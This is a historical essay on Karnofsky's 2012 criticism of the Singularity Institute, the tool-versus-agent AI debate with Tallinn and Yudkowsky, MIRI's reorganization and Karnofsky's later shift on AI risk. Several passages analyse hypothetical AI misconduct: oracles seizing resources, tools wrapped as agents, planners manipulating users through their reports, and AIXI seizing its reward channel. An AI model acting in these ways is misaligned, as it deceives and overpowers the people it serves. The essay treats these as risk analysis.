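# After Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute: Muehlhauser's reply, the institute's reorganization and Karnofsky's change of mind on AI risk

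## The dispute: Karnofsky's 2011 emails with Jaan Tallinn and his 2012 criticism

Holden Karnofsky is a co-founder of GiveWell, an American organization that evaluates charities and advises donors. In May 2012 he published a long argument against donating to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2016 he had made those dangers a top priority of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. He had also explained publicly why his views had changed. The participants published much of their debate, which took place largely in writing, so readers can check which points changed his mind.

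The institute was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Its staff expected an AGI to pursue some goal and to be powerful enough to achieve it, and they thought almost any goal would be disastrous unless someone specified it very carefully. They used the term Friendly AI for a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humans, and they wanted to work out the theory for building one. Karnofsky's best-known objection rests on a distinction between agents and tools. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself to achieve a goal. A tool AI calculates and reports options to a person, who decides whether to act. People at the institute already called an AI that only answers questions an Oracle, and they treated Karnofsky's tool as a kind of Oracle.

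In a short blog post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. In the comments he explained that supporters' arguments struck him as a form of Pascal's Mugging, the argument that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff should decide what one does. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers, but he had no such number for the institute's chance of success, only a sense that it was very unlikely. He interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 (Karnofsky, 2011) and talked to one of its major donors three months later.

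### The phone call and the three oracles

The donor was Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of their call of 10 May 2011, along with the emails that followed, which run to 24 June. Dario Amodei, who later advised Karnofsky on AI, also took part in the call. The exchange took place about a year before Karnofsky publicly criticized the institute.

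Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and he said this gave him the mindset of someone with a terminal disease. He wanted the institute to build safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behavior strayed from what people expected. Karnofsky replied that this seemed a bit like designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet. Tallinn had also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they imagined, in which case the steps they expected to defuse it might set it off.

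Near the end of the call, Karnofsky raised an idea they discussed for the next six weeks. He argued that if people can design a computer to calculate what the world will look like after various actions, they can surely design it to only report the results. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself might be dangerous, since a powerful program could seize resources to compute its answer. Karnofsky followed up by email with a comparison to arithmetic. Once people understood how to make machines do arithmetic, machines overtook humans almost overnight without having to rewrite their own code, and he suggested the same might happen with prediction. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered".

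Tallinn replied a day later with three cases. In the first, the oracle is too weak to predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware, so it is not really more powerful than its makers and there is no sudden takeoff to discuss. In the second, it can predict those effects better than its developers can and makes the changes, which is the runaway self-improvement that the institute feared. In the third, it could improve itself but for some reason does not. Tallinn considered this last case unstable, because anyone could connect the oracle to a trivial "master program" with a measurable goal. He imagined one that keeps asking the oracle which packets of data to send over the Internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere.

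Karnofsky accepted the analysis and said he had in mind the oracle that does not modify itself. He agreed that it would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world than about a runaway master program. He could not see how research on Friendliness would help with that, because a greedy user would ignore it. Tallinn agreed that the research would not do much good once such an oracle existed, but wrote that it might help someone build a Friendly AI first.

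They also disagreed about which case was more likely. Tallinn expected developers to use early versions of an AGI to write the later ones, much as programmers use compilers to compile themselves. Karnofsky thought that a program could teach itself chess by trial and error because the rules of chess can be simulated, whereas nobody can simulate the whole world. He argued that programmers would already need to understand general intelligence to judge whether a change to an AGI's code was an improvement, and that with this understanding they could build the oracle directly. He added that superhuman chess programs had come from humans writing good algorithms, not from programs starting with the rules alone. This was a fair point in 2011, but DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone in 2017.

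### The Google Maps AGI

Karnofsky called his alternative the Google Maps AGI, since it would show plans the way Google Maps shows routes. On 18 May he wrote it out as a few lines of code. In simplified form:

```
work out from the user's request how to score outcomes
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value   = score(outcome)
    if value beats the best so far, remember this action
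report(best action)
```

The data stay fixed. Only the prediction step needs to exceed what people and computers could already do, and Karnofsky pictured that step as the human method of prediction running on much better hardware.

Suppose a user asks how to get medicine to a flooded town, and the options are to send a truck, a helicopter or a boat. The program predicts the consequences of each and scores them 4, 9 and 7. It first stores the truck as the best option, then replaces it with the helicopter, and keeps the helicopter because the boat scores lower. The last line then displays the helicopter plan with its expected consequences. If the user knows that the only pilot is ill, they can rule out helicopters and run the program again, and it will select the boat.

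If the last line said "carry out" instead of "report", the predictions and scores would be the same, but the helicopter would take off without anyone having approved it. Run in a loop with a fixed goal, the program would be an agent. Tallinn's master program is essentially this, and it requires no further advance in AI. When Tallinn asked whether the extension was trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". His defense relied mostly on how people would behave. Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, and he thought no reasonable person would find that easy or tempting.

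Tallinn's other worry was the prediction step. He asked what the program would do with a hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and what mechanism would guarantee that its efforts had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky considered the step just a formula, since people predict the consequences of actions all the time without performing them. Tallinn thought the function had become a place to hide every problem of AGI. He suspected that the Google Maps AGI was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well below human level at something important like programming, or a disguised oracle that looked safe because he and Karnofsky had considered only narrow uses of it.

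Karnofsky rejected both descriptions. He argued that millions of years of evolutionary trial and error had shaped human prediction, so even a far more intelligent machine might improve on it only slightly. And if the machine could improve itself, its owner might still prefer to ask it for superweapons or medical advances straight away. Tallinn replied that human cognition had evolved recently, from unsuitable materials, and under selection for gene survival rather than for thinking well. Karnofsky accepted some of this and concluded that there was a substantial probability of either view being right.

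Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, went through the code in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), beginning with the line about considering every possible action. No real planner does that, because a plan of 20 steps with 10 options at each step has 10^20 versions, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. Route planners use a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore, and the faster methods guarantee only a route within some known factor of the best one. The answer therefore depends on the search method as well as on what the user wants. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns does, but computer scientists took 30 years to arrive at a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. They did it by inventing new algorithms, which unaided human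 planning could not have matched at any speed. A machine meant to outdo them would have to do original research and write its own code, so "the human method on better hardware" would no longer describe it well.

He then counted four parts that the code names without explaining. He called them "magical", by which he meant only that nobody had yet said how they work:

- understanding what the user wants;
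- modeling the world well enough to predict consequences;
- choosing a good plan without examining all of them;
- explaining the plan to the user.

Yudkowsky argued that it is hard to make a program explain its recommendations. The true explanation for a chess computer's pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, humans could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as promised. A program required to produce plans that people understand would have to choose its words for their effect on a reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

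The code fails as a design, but Karnofsky offered it only as an illustration, and a planner that finds merely good plans can display them as well as a perfect planner can. The problem for his proposal is its assumption that displaying a plan is harmless. If the program chooses its reports for their effect on the reader, reporting is itself an action. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a 2012 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, replied that a tool would tend to find the best answer in one step and present it in another, and that someone would have to program a manipulative tool on purpose. The real question about tools seems to be how people will build AI, and the words "tool" and "agent" do not settle that.

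### Where the two men stopped

On 24 June Tallinn tried to summarize Karnofsky's position. He wrote that Karnofsky thought it at least 99% likely that, barring asteroids, wars and the like, the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, it would have no side effects such as seizing resources or giving manipulative answers, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% just because there were "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% once he weighed the other evidence.

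If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply. Three parts at 90% each give 73% together, and reaching 99% together requires about 99.7% for each. Tallinn's 10% requires only about 46% for each part, and his 1% about 22%. The parts are probably not independent, because developers careful enough to build a predictor without side effects would also be careful about how they used it. That helps Karnofsky's argument only slightly. Each part would still need to be at least 99% likely, because the three together can't be more likely than the least likely one.

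Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his position, but was perhaps close enough for the time being. Later that day he added, as a qualification, that he thought the most likely future was one in which narrow AI, software that is very good at a limited range of tasks, made the institute's work moot before any AGI existed. Another strong possibility was that the whole framework was wrong and the conversation would look silly in 50 years. He gave most of the remaining probability, which was fairly small, to the Google Maps AGI.

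Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that narrow AI overtakes the institute's work, a 30% chance that the framework is wrong, and a 10% chance that an AGI of the kind they were discussing comes first. If the Google Maps AGI accounts for four fifths of that last 10%, the institute's work matters in 2% of futures. If it accounts for only one tenth, as Tallinn thought, the figure is 9%. So Karnofsky could have been badly wrong about the Google Maps AGI and still have thought that the institute's work would probably come to nothing. Narrow AI has the largest share of the probability in this example, and the two men were partly arguing about different claims there. Tallinn put the chance that narrow AI would prevent AGI from happening at well under 50%. Karnofsky's argument required much less than that, only that a team with good enough software (he suggested a "philosopher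 AI") could redo the institute's research quickly. Tallinn's better reply was that somebody would have to want to do it, and the narrow-AI developers he had met were mostly unaware of the problem.

As for the ANDs, Karnofsky pointed out that any prediction can be rephrased as a long string of conditions. He thought the claim with too many conditions was "the institute's work is useful." His point is fair, and it means that counting conditions could not settle the matter for either side. He believed that he and Tallinn disagreed far more about philosophy and how people would behave than about computer science. He repeated this when GiveWell released the exchange, and a LessWrong reader copied his remarks into *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*. Tallinn did not find this explanation very useful. He wrote that they had found a concrete disagreement about a probability, and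 that this alone explained why they valued the institute so differently.

Tallinn had also conceded that if Karnofsky could establish all three parts of the claim, the institute's current work probably would not apply to a Google Maps AGI, though someone who knew that work better might disagree. Yudkowsky later did. He expected a planning oracle and an agent to look much alike inside, and he would have hired mostly the same people to build either one.

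### The May 2012 post

Karnofsky (2012) published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, where many of the institute's supporters wrote. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky said the arguments were his alone. The post made three numbered objections.

Objection 1 was that an AGI built to maximize a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built such a machine and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched it on, which made him more pessimistic about goal-driven AI on this point than the people he was criticizing. He argued that the goal, its formal version or the machine's model of the world might be wrong, and that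 complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, in which people try something, see the result and correct course.

In Objection 2, Karnofsky argued that the institute had neglected the distinction between tools and agents. Both kinds of program calculate which action would maximize some quantity given the data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while an agent executes the action. Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, so he thought tools should be the default picture of AGI. In 2011 he had described the Google Maps AGI as a form of Oracle, but he now insisted that they were different. The Oracles he had read about were agents locked in a box, whereas a tool, he argued, has no wants and so no reason to deceive anyone. He also answered the argument that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone so reckless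 would not pause to use Friendliness theory either, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. He concluded that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase it.

In Objection 3 Karnofsky called the institute's scenario conjunctive, meaning that it required several claims to all be true, and each one made it less likely. AGI had to arrive in a sudden jump, before narrower tools had transformed the world or the study of the problem. It also had to be a kind of AGI for which "intelligent" and "Friendly" were separate properties, whereas programmers had judged an assistant like Siri intelligent by how helpful it was. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless. He had made largely the same qualification, without a number, in his last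 emails to Tallinn.

Karnofsky was blunter about the organization. He found its arguments weak, its endorsements unimpressive and its publications few, and he thought its staff were spending their time on blog posts and "rationality training" instead of AI. He saw no good evidence for their apparent belief that they were unusually rational, and he thought they had passed up chances to test it. He had already suggested to Tallinn that the institute try to produce something commercially useful, such as translation software, as a check on itself. Tallinn replied that nobody expects a cure for a terminal disease to have other uses. Karnofsky also cited a theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. In the institute's favor, he said that its people were sincere and that its new leadership seemed to care about transparency.

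Karnofsky advised against donating to the institute and thought that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving it. He still considered reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, a promising area for philanthropy, and he suggested that committed donors set money aside in a fund for other groups working on it. He said that better achievements, endorsements or arguments might change his views. He offered to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of arguments in reply, provided that the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, or a majority of its board had authorized them.

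## Muehlhauser's reply and the institute's reorganization into MIRI

Muehlhauser had run the institute for about six months when Karnofsky's post appeared. He first answered the criticism of its management in a long comment that listed recent improvements. He answered the rest on 10 July 2012 in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, also on LessWrong. He authorized these two pieces and Yudkowsky's essay on tool AI as the institute's reply. The three totaled 13,940 words, of the 50,000 that Karnofsky had offered to read.

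### The case for funding the institute

Muehlhauser began with existential risk in general and took the argument from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, extinction would forfeit 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. Muehlhauser addressed his case to people who already valued future lives and put off addressing everyone else.

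He then gave two reasons for putting AI ahead of other existential risks. A Friendly AI could prevent other catastrophes, whereas a world that had dealt with engineered viruses would still face AI a few decades later. He also thought AI was probably the first such risk people would face, partly because it was more likely to kill everyone. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war or a pandemic in bunkers, but a hostile superintelligence could look for survivors.

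A reader objected that this equated managing AI risk with building a Friendly AI, when governments might ban dangerous research instead. Muehlhauser replied that nuclear weapons require rare material and heavy equipment, which governments can track to some degree, while AI research requires a few computers. That answer was reasonable in 2012 but is much weaker now that the most capable systems depend on huge data centers of specialized chips.

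Muehlhauser thought the institute and Bostrom's group at Oxford complemented each other. Oxford's name helped with journals, policymakers and the press, while the institute was free to do more unusual work. Yudkowsky had written the Sequences, a very long series of essays on rationality, and a Harry Potter fan fiction that Muehlhauser credited with attracting mathematicians and programmers. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Muehlhauser named three projects it could probably do better than Oxford: a scholarly wiki on AI risk, unusual ways of reaching young mathematicians, and a written account of the open problems in Friendly AI. The last is the most convincing, because Yudkowsky had spent far more time on the mathematics than anyone else.

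### The answers to Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky had argued that even an AGI with a carefully checked "Friendly" goal would probably cause a catastrophe. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added other difficulties, such as an AI whose values change for the worse when it revises its model of the world. But he thought that not trying to build one would almost certainly lead to an unfriendly AI. He therefore argued that the objection had force only if Karnofsky could point to something safer. Karnofsky had proposed tool AI.

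Muehlhauser was right that Karnofsky's pessimism about Friendly AI did not by itself settle whether a Friendly AI project was worth having. A project with a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe is worth having if the chance without it is 99%, but a terrible idea if the chance without it is 20%. Karnofsky answered in the comments that the safer approach did not have to be tool AI, since it might be one that nobody had thought of yet. Muehlhauser replied that a self-improving agent was only one of the designs the institute was considering, and that choosing among designs was part of its job. He added that they seemed to be talking past each other on this point. He was right about that too, because the value of the project depends on how dangerous the world would be without it, and neither of them argued for a figure.

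Muehlhauser mostly summarized Yudkowsky's views on tools. The institute wanted to recruit specialists in working out what a mathematical design would do in the real world, a skill Yudkowsky thought both tools and agents would require. His example was AIXI, a formula for an ideal reward-seeking agent. A specialist who reads the equations sees that the agent would try to seize the channel that delivers its rewards. It might also drop an anvil on its head, because the formula places the agent outside the world it acts on.

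Muehlhauser added that people have strong incentives to build agents, because agents are powerful. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. If each of the seven has a 90% chance of sticking to tools, the chance that all of them do is only 48%. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed that tools alone would be enough. Karnofsky had suggested using a tool-AGI to work out how to make a safe agent, and Muehlhauser accepted that a Friendly AI team might do that if it found a safe way.

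The seventh team is a good reason not to rely on tools, but a weaker reason to donate to the institute because, as Karnofsky had argued, a team that reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too. The theory would help mainly in the way Tallinn had suggested, if somebody else built a Friendly AI first.

To the charge that the institute's scenario was conjunctive, Muehlhauser replied that the case for working on AI risk did not require a sudden takeoff, although the institute's name and much of Yudkowsky's writing suggested that it did. His version had four steps:

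1. Machines eventually perform most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily.
2. These machines do not necessarily do things that people like.
3. People can improve the odds, for example through research on safe goals, on ways to limit AI and on coordination between developers.
4. They should start now, because the research may take a long time, few people are doing it, and the change may come quickly.

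It could come quickly through, for example, what he called a computing overhang. If the hardware for AGI exists long before the software, plenty of suitable computers will already exist when somebody writes the program. The world could then go from one AGI to 10 billion as fast as people can copy files, without any AGI having improved itself.

All four claims must still hold, and at 80% each, their combined probability is 41%. But each claim could come true in several ways, so a reader can doubt runaway self-improvement and still accept the argument. The conclusion is vaguer as a result. The four claims show that somebody should work on AI risk, but a donor needs further premises to justify supporting this particular institute. One commenter pointed out that if the first AGI takes thousands of people to build, a nonprofit is unlikely ever to have the resources.

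### Concessions, disputes and the theft

Muehlhauser conceded much more about the organization. He agreed that its arguments were often vague, and quoted a writer who had tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's side of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson and ended up with very little. He agreed that it lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought its staff were more rational than most people, but that they, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were. He also thought its leaders had often managed it badly. He said the institute had spent so little time on theory because, until recently, it had lacked the money and the potential recruits for a research team.

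Muehlhauser disagreed that the institute should prove itself with commercial products, because he thought they would distract from its mission. In Karnofsky's February 2011 interview, the institute's staff had raised a different worry, that marketable discoveries might help someone build an unsafe AGI. Muehlhauser accepted that the institute should test itself against quick results where it could, and he mentioned that Bostrom's group, which also studied the distant future, had won awards and published many peer-reviewed papers. That example supports Karnofsky's case, since he had asked for this kind of outside recognition.

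Muehlhauser and Karnofsky also disagreed about whether success is evidence of rationality. Muehlhauser cited psychological research finding that rationality only weakly predicts success, and said that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable way to succeed. Karnofsky replied that rationality strongly predicts success among people as privileged as the institute's supporters. Muehlhauser answered that the studies had looked at privileged Westerners. Another commenter suggested that psychologists mostly test for obvious errors, such as letting a random number influence an estimate, while Karnofsky was worried about more serious mistakes in practical life. If that is right, the studies Muehlhauser cited do not refute Karnofsky's claim.

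Karnofsky had suggested that committed donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor can recommend grants later. Muehlhauser warned that the charity did not have to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that the large providers were unlikely to overrule donors. Muehlhauser looked into it and soon agreed, but he still thought that reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one.

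Muehlhauser said that two former employees had committed the 2009 theft. Earlier in 2012 the institute had won judgments requiring both to repay everything, and it had recovered several thousand dollars. It had also consolidated its bank accounts, which at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked regularly. A reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never donate to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser replied that looking for a free audit was around number 27 on his urgent to-do list. He said that California required an audit only above $2 million a year in donations, and that the institute was interviewing bookkeepers because its books had to be in order before an accountant could audit them.

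### Karnofsky's response

Karnofsky's main reply in the comments was about the institute's purpose, which might be to build a Friendly AGI, to develop a theory that other builders could use, or to reduce AI risk by any means available. He agreed that several of his criticisms lost force if the purpose was the broad one. But he thought a broader mission raised the standard, because donors could no longer compare one specific theory with its rivals and check whether the group delivered it. They would have to trust that its people were exceptional. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit, but did not think they were enough to earn that trust.

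This is the strongest point in Karnofsky's reply, because it gives a reason not to donate even if Muehlhauser's broader description of the institute is right. But Karnofsky doesn't define the standard. The LessWrong commenter Wei Dai asked him to describe an organization that would meet it, and to estimate the chance of one appearing within five or ten years if donors saved their money. Muehlhauser said he would also like to know.

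Karnofsky also rejected the premises of the case for funding, including the idea that existential risk should dominate everyone's giving. He thought Muehlhauser had shown how valuable it would be to solve the AI problem, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. He wanted to compare the institute with every charity seeking donations, while Muehlhauser had mostly compared it with one other group working on AI risk. Both men traced these differences to their views on Pascal's Mugging, a subject Muehlhauser left to a forthcoming post by another writer. A donor who shared Karnofsky's starting point would therefore have found little in Muehlhauser's reply to change their mind.

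### How the Singularity Institute became MIRI

In the February 2011 interview, staff said the institute spent about $500,000 a year. A program for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, more than a third of the total. The institute's income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, and a colleague wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet.

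Muehlhauser arrived as an intern that April. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he recalled spending over a hundred hours on the organization's first strategic plan, which it published in August as *Strategic Plan* (2011). He joined the staff in September and became executive director in November. In May 2012 he said that the institute had previously had no working donor database, no staff work logs and almost no detailed records of project costs, and had ignored its accountant's advice. He said it now had all three, was working with the accountant, and expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He claimed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of organization.

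Yudkowsky commented that none of this could have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He wrote that most of the changes were cheap and came straight out of a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He blamed "a gap in general rationality", which was close to Karnofsky's own diagnosis. Yudkowsky then clarified that he could not run the organization himself, and that donations had kept it running until it found somebody who could. That is a fair point against Karnofsky's advice to withhold money, though it does not show that the institute was the best use of the money.

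The dates support Muehlhauser's claim that the reforms began before the criticism. The strategic plan came out nine months before Karnofsky's post. By December 2011, according to *A brief summary of recent happenings*, staff were keeping work logs and preparing a curriculum for a separate rationality organization, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and took over the rationality training that Karnofsky later complained about. Karnofsky's earlier private criticism could have had some influence, since he told the staff in February 2011 that they had few impressive achievements or endorsements. But they replied that they were already trying to publish more, so there is little evidence that it did.

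The other large changes came after the post, and the institute explained them differently. Singularity University, a separate organization, acquired the Singularity Summit in December 2012. MIRI (2013) explained on 30 January that, as part of the sale, the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI still helped to produce the Summit, but put little effort into it. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser wrote that its community of supporters had grown large enough for it to turn to research. He later wrote in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that this had been a goal for roughly a decade.

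MIRI planned to do mathematical research, and set out its reasons in its strategy for the year (MIRI 2013), after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. Good research on strategy was hard to buy, because few people knew enough to do it, but a mathematician could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and work on it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. One such problem comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This creates a difficulty for an AI that rewrites itself only after proving the new version safe. If the new version will act on proofs from the same formal system, the AI cannot show that those proofs are reliable.

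The first workshop ran from 11 to 18 November 2012, and MIRI (2013) listed four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees. They worked on a related limit, the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The group devised a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, and avoids Tarski's result by allowing a vanishingly small error. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on the draft within hours of its appearing online. The second workshop, in April 2013, had 12 participants, and MIRI expected later ones to cost about $5,000 each.

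These changes met part of Karnofsky's criticism. MIRI had stopped doing almost everything except research, its purpose was narrower and easier to judge, and outside mathematicians could check its proofs. But it had also committed itself more firmly to Friendliness theory, which he expected to be irrelevant. If his post had been the main cause of the changes, MIRI would more likely have moved away from that theory. The post may have hurried some of them, but nothing in the record suggests it did much more.

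The new approach produced some measurable results. MIRI's *2013 in Review* counted 227 serious applications to its workshops in the second half of the year. MIRI had by then judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of them attended a workshop in 2013. It had had little or no earlier contact with about half of those 23. These figures measure interest in the problems and do not show whether the mathematics would make AI safer. In a companion review of MIRI's operations (2013), Muehlhauser admitted that he had not found good numerical measures of what MIRI actually cared about.

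### The October 2013 conversation

Karnofsky kept talking to MIRI. On 27 October 2013 he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, along with Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysics researcher at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky explained that he had called the meeting because he and the two Stanford researchers often agreed that MIRI's strategy was bad, although he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. He asked whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself or produce research for everyone, whether its technical problems would prove useful, and whether it was attracting the right people.

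Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to some random AGI project 30 years later, because the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser gave more varied reasons for doing the mathematics. He thought people would learn some things about strategy only by trying to design safe systems, and he wanted the smartest people in the world thinking about both strategy and design.

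Much of the argument was about machine learning. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system trained by Google into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was willing to, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system made no decisions about how the AI should change itself. He was much less willing to trust tests of a whole AI. After 1,000 random draws from a barrel had all been good, he would trust the next one, but a system that became superintelligent would no longer be in the conditions under which people had tested it. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI.

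MIRI (2014) published the 62-page transcript with a summary of the disagreements. Karnofsky still expected that many of the hard problems would be easier to solve later, with the help of advanced tools, and Yudkowsky still doubted that there would be time. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a question-answering oracle was fairly plausible and that looking inside one should not be too hard. Yudkowsky disagreed on both points. Steinhardt and Amodei have turned out to be right about the kind of system people would build, since the first general-purpose AIs in wide use were statistical models that answer questions. Yudkowsky was closer about how hard it would be to look inside them. He expected such programs to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later, and researchers still understand them poorly.

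Another meeting followed on 16 January 2014. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) also lists earlier meetings on research methods and on the indirect effects of doing good. So by then Karnofsky had much better information about MIRI than in 2012, although the October meeting had left the main technical disputes unresolved.

On 6 May 2015, in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, which he started on 1 June. He promised in the *June 2015 Newsletter* to remain a donor and close advisor. His successor, Nate Soares, had taught himself much of the necessary mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended courses before attending a workshop in 2013. MIRI has worked mainly on policy and public outreach since the change of course described in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy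 Update* (2024). This work includes Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

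## Why Karnofsky changed his mind between 2012 and 2015

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a powerful AI goals that match what people want, was a real risk. He explained how he came to this view in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a blog post of 6 September 2016, and at greater length in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He published both because Open Philanthropy deliberately gives a few people's judgment a lot of weight in deciding what to fund. He was recalling views from up to nine years earlier, but some of what he said and wrote during that time is public, and it mostly supports his account.

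### The inference from silence

Karnofsky first heard MIRI's ideas in 2007, and even then he accepted much of the reasoning. He thought extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and could be among the most important developments in history, and he saw no particular reason to assume that its goals would match human ones. But he felt unqualified to judge, so he looked at who agreed. Almost nobody with relevant expertise had endorsed MIRI. His reasoning, as he reconstructed it in the longer document, went roughly like this:

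1. The more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of recognized experts studies it.
2. The experts on MIRI's topics were presumably computer scientists, and they did not endorse its arguments.
3. They therefore probably had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to engage.

The tool-agent distinction came later, as Karnofsky's guess at what the counterarguments were. He had not considered it important until about mid-2011. Then he found that MIRI's supporters could not give him a good explanation of why AGI would be an agent, while friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive. He concluded that he had probably identified what the experts were thinking. Objection 2 of his 2012 post was therefore partly a hypothesis about other people's reasons, and he could lose confidence in it by learning more about those people, even if nobody refuted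 it.

### What AI researchers turned out to think

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that most of their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them. These colleagues did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

Karnofsky still tended to defer to experts, as the transcript of a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) shows. The three men met on 16 January and talked mainly about how much weight to give the far future. Yudkowsky thought that most of the value there will ever be lies beyond the solar system. Karnofsky said he would easily change his mind about that if experts on the subject agreed. When Yudkowsky offered to collect endorsements, Karnofsky replied that this was probably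 a more productive way to persuade him. At the end he said that he often heard an argument and thought it was "probably wrong for reasons I just can't think of right now". He also still considered AGI overwhelmingly likely to turn out well.

The meeting did change his opinion of the people. Karnofsky complained that supporters kept sending him Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk first, which left out whether others were already doing the work. Yudkowsky agreed with the objection. He added that he had coined the term "Pascal's Mugging" to name a mistake, and that he put the risk from AI above 50%. Karnofsky later said this conversation helped persuade him that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute seldom relied on tiny probabilities and generally expected to defend figures such as 1% or 10%. That dealt with his 2010 complaint, but it did not explain why the experts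 were silent.

GiveWell began a "shallow investigation" of AI risk the same month, a brief look at a topic to decide whether it deserves more research. Its staff published notes from interviews with three senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook. In *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell explained the silence among AI researchers. He said they associated the subject with science fiction or took it as an attack on their field, were busy with nearer problems, and had no technical framework for studying this one. A panel of the main American AI association had also looked at the risks a few years earlier and concluded that the technology was too distant to be of present concern. Of these reasons, only the panel's conclusion is an argument against concern about AI risk, and Russell thought recent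 progress had weakened it. He was already worried about AI, so he was not a neutral witness, but his description matched what Karnofsky was hearing in San Francisco.

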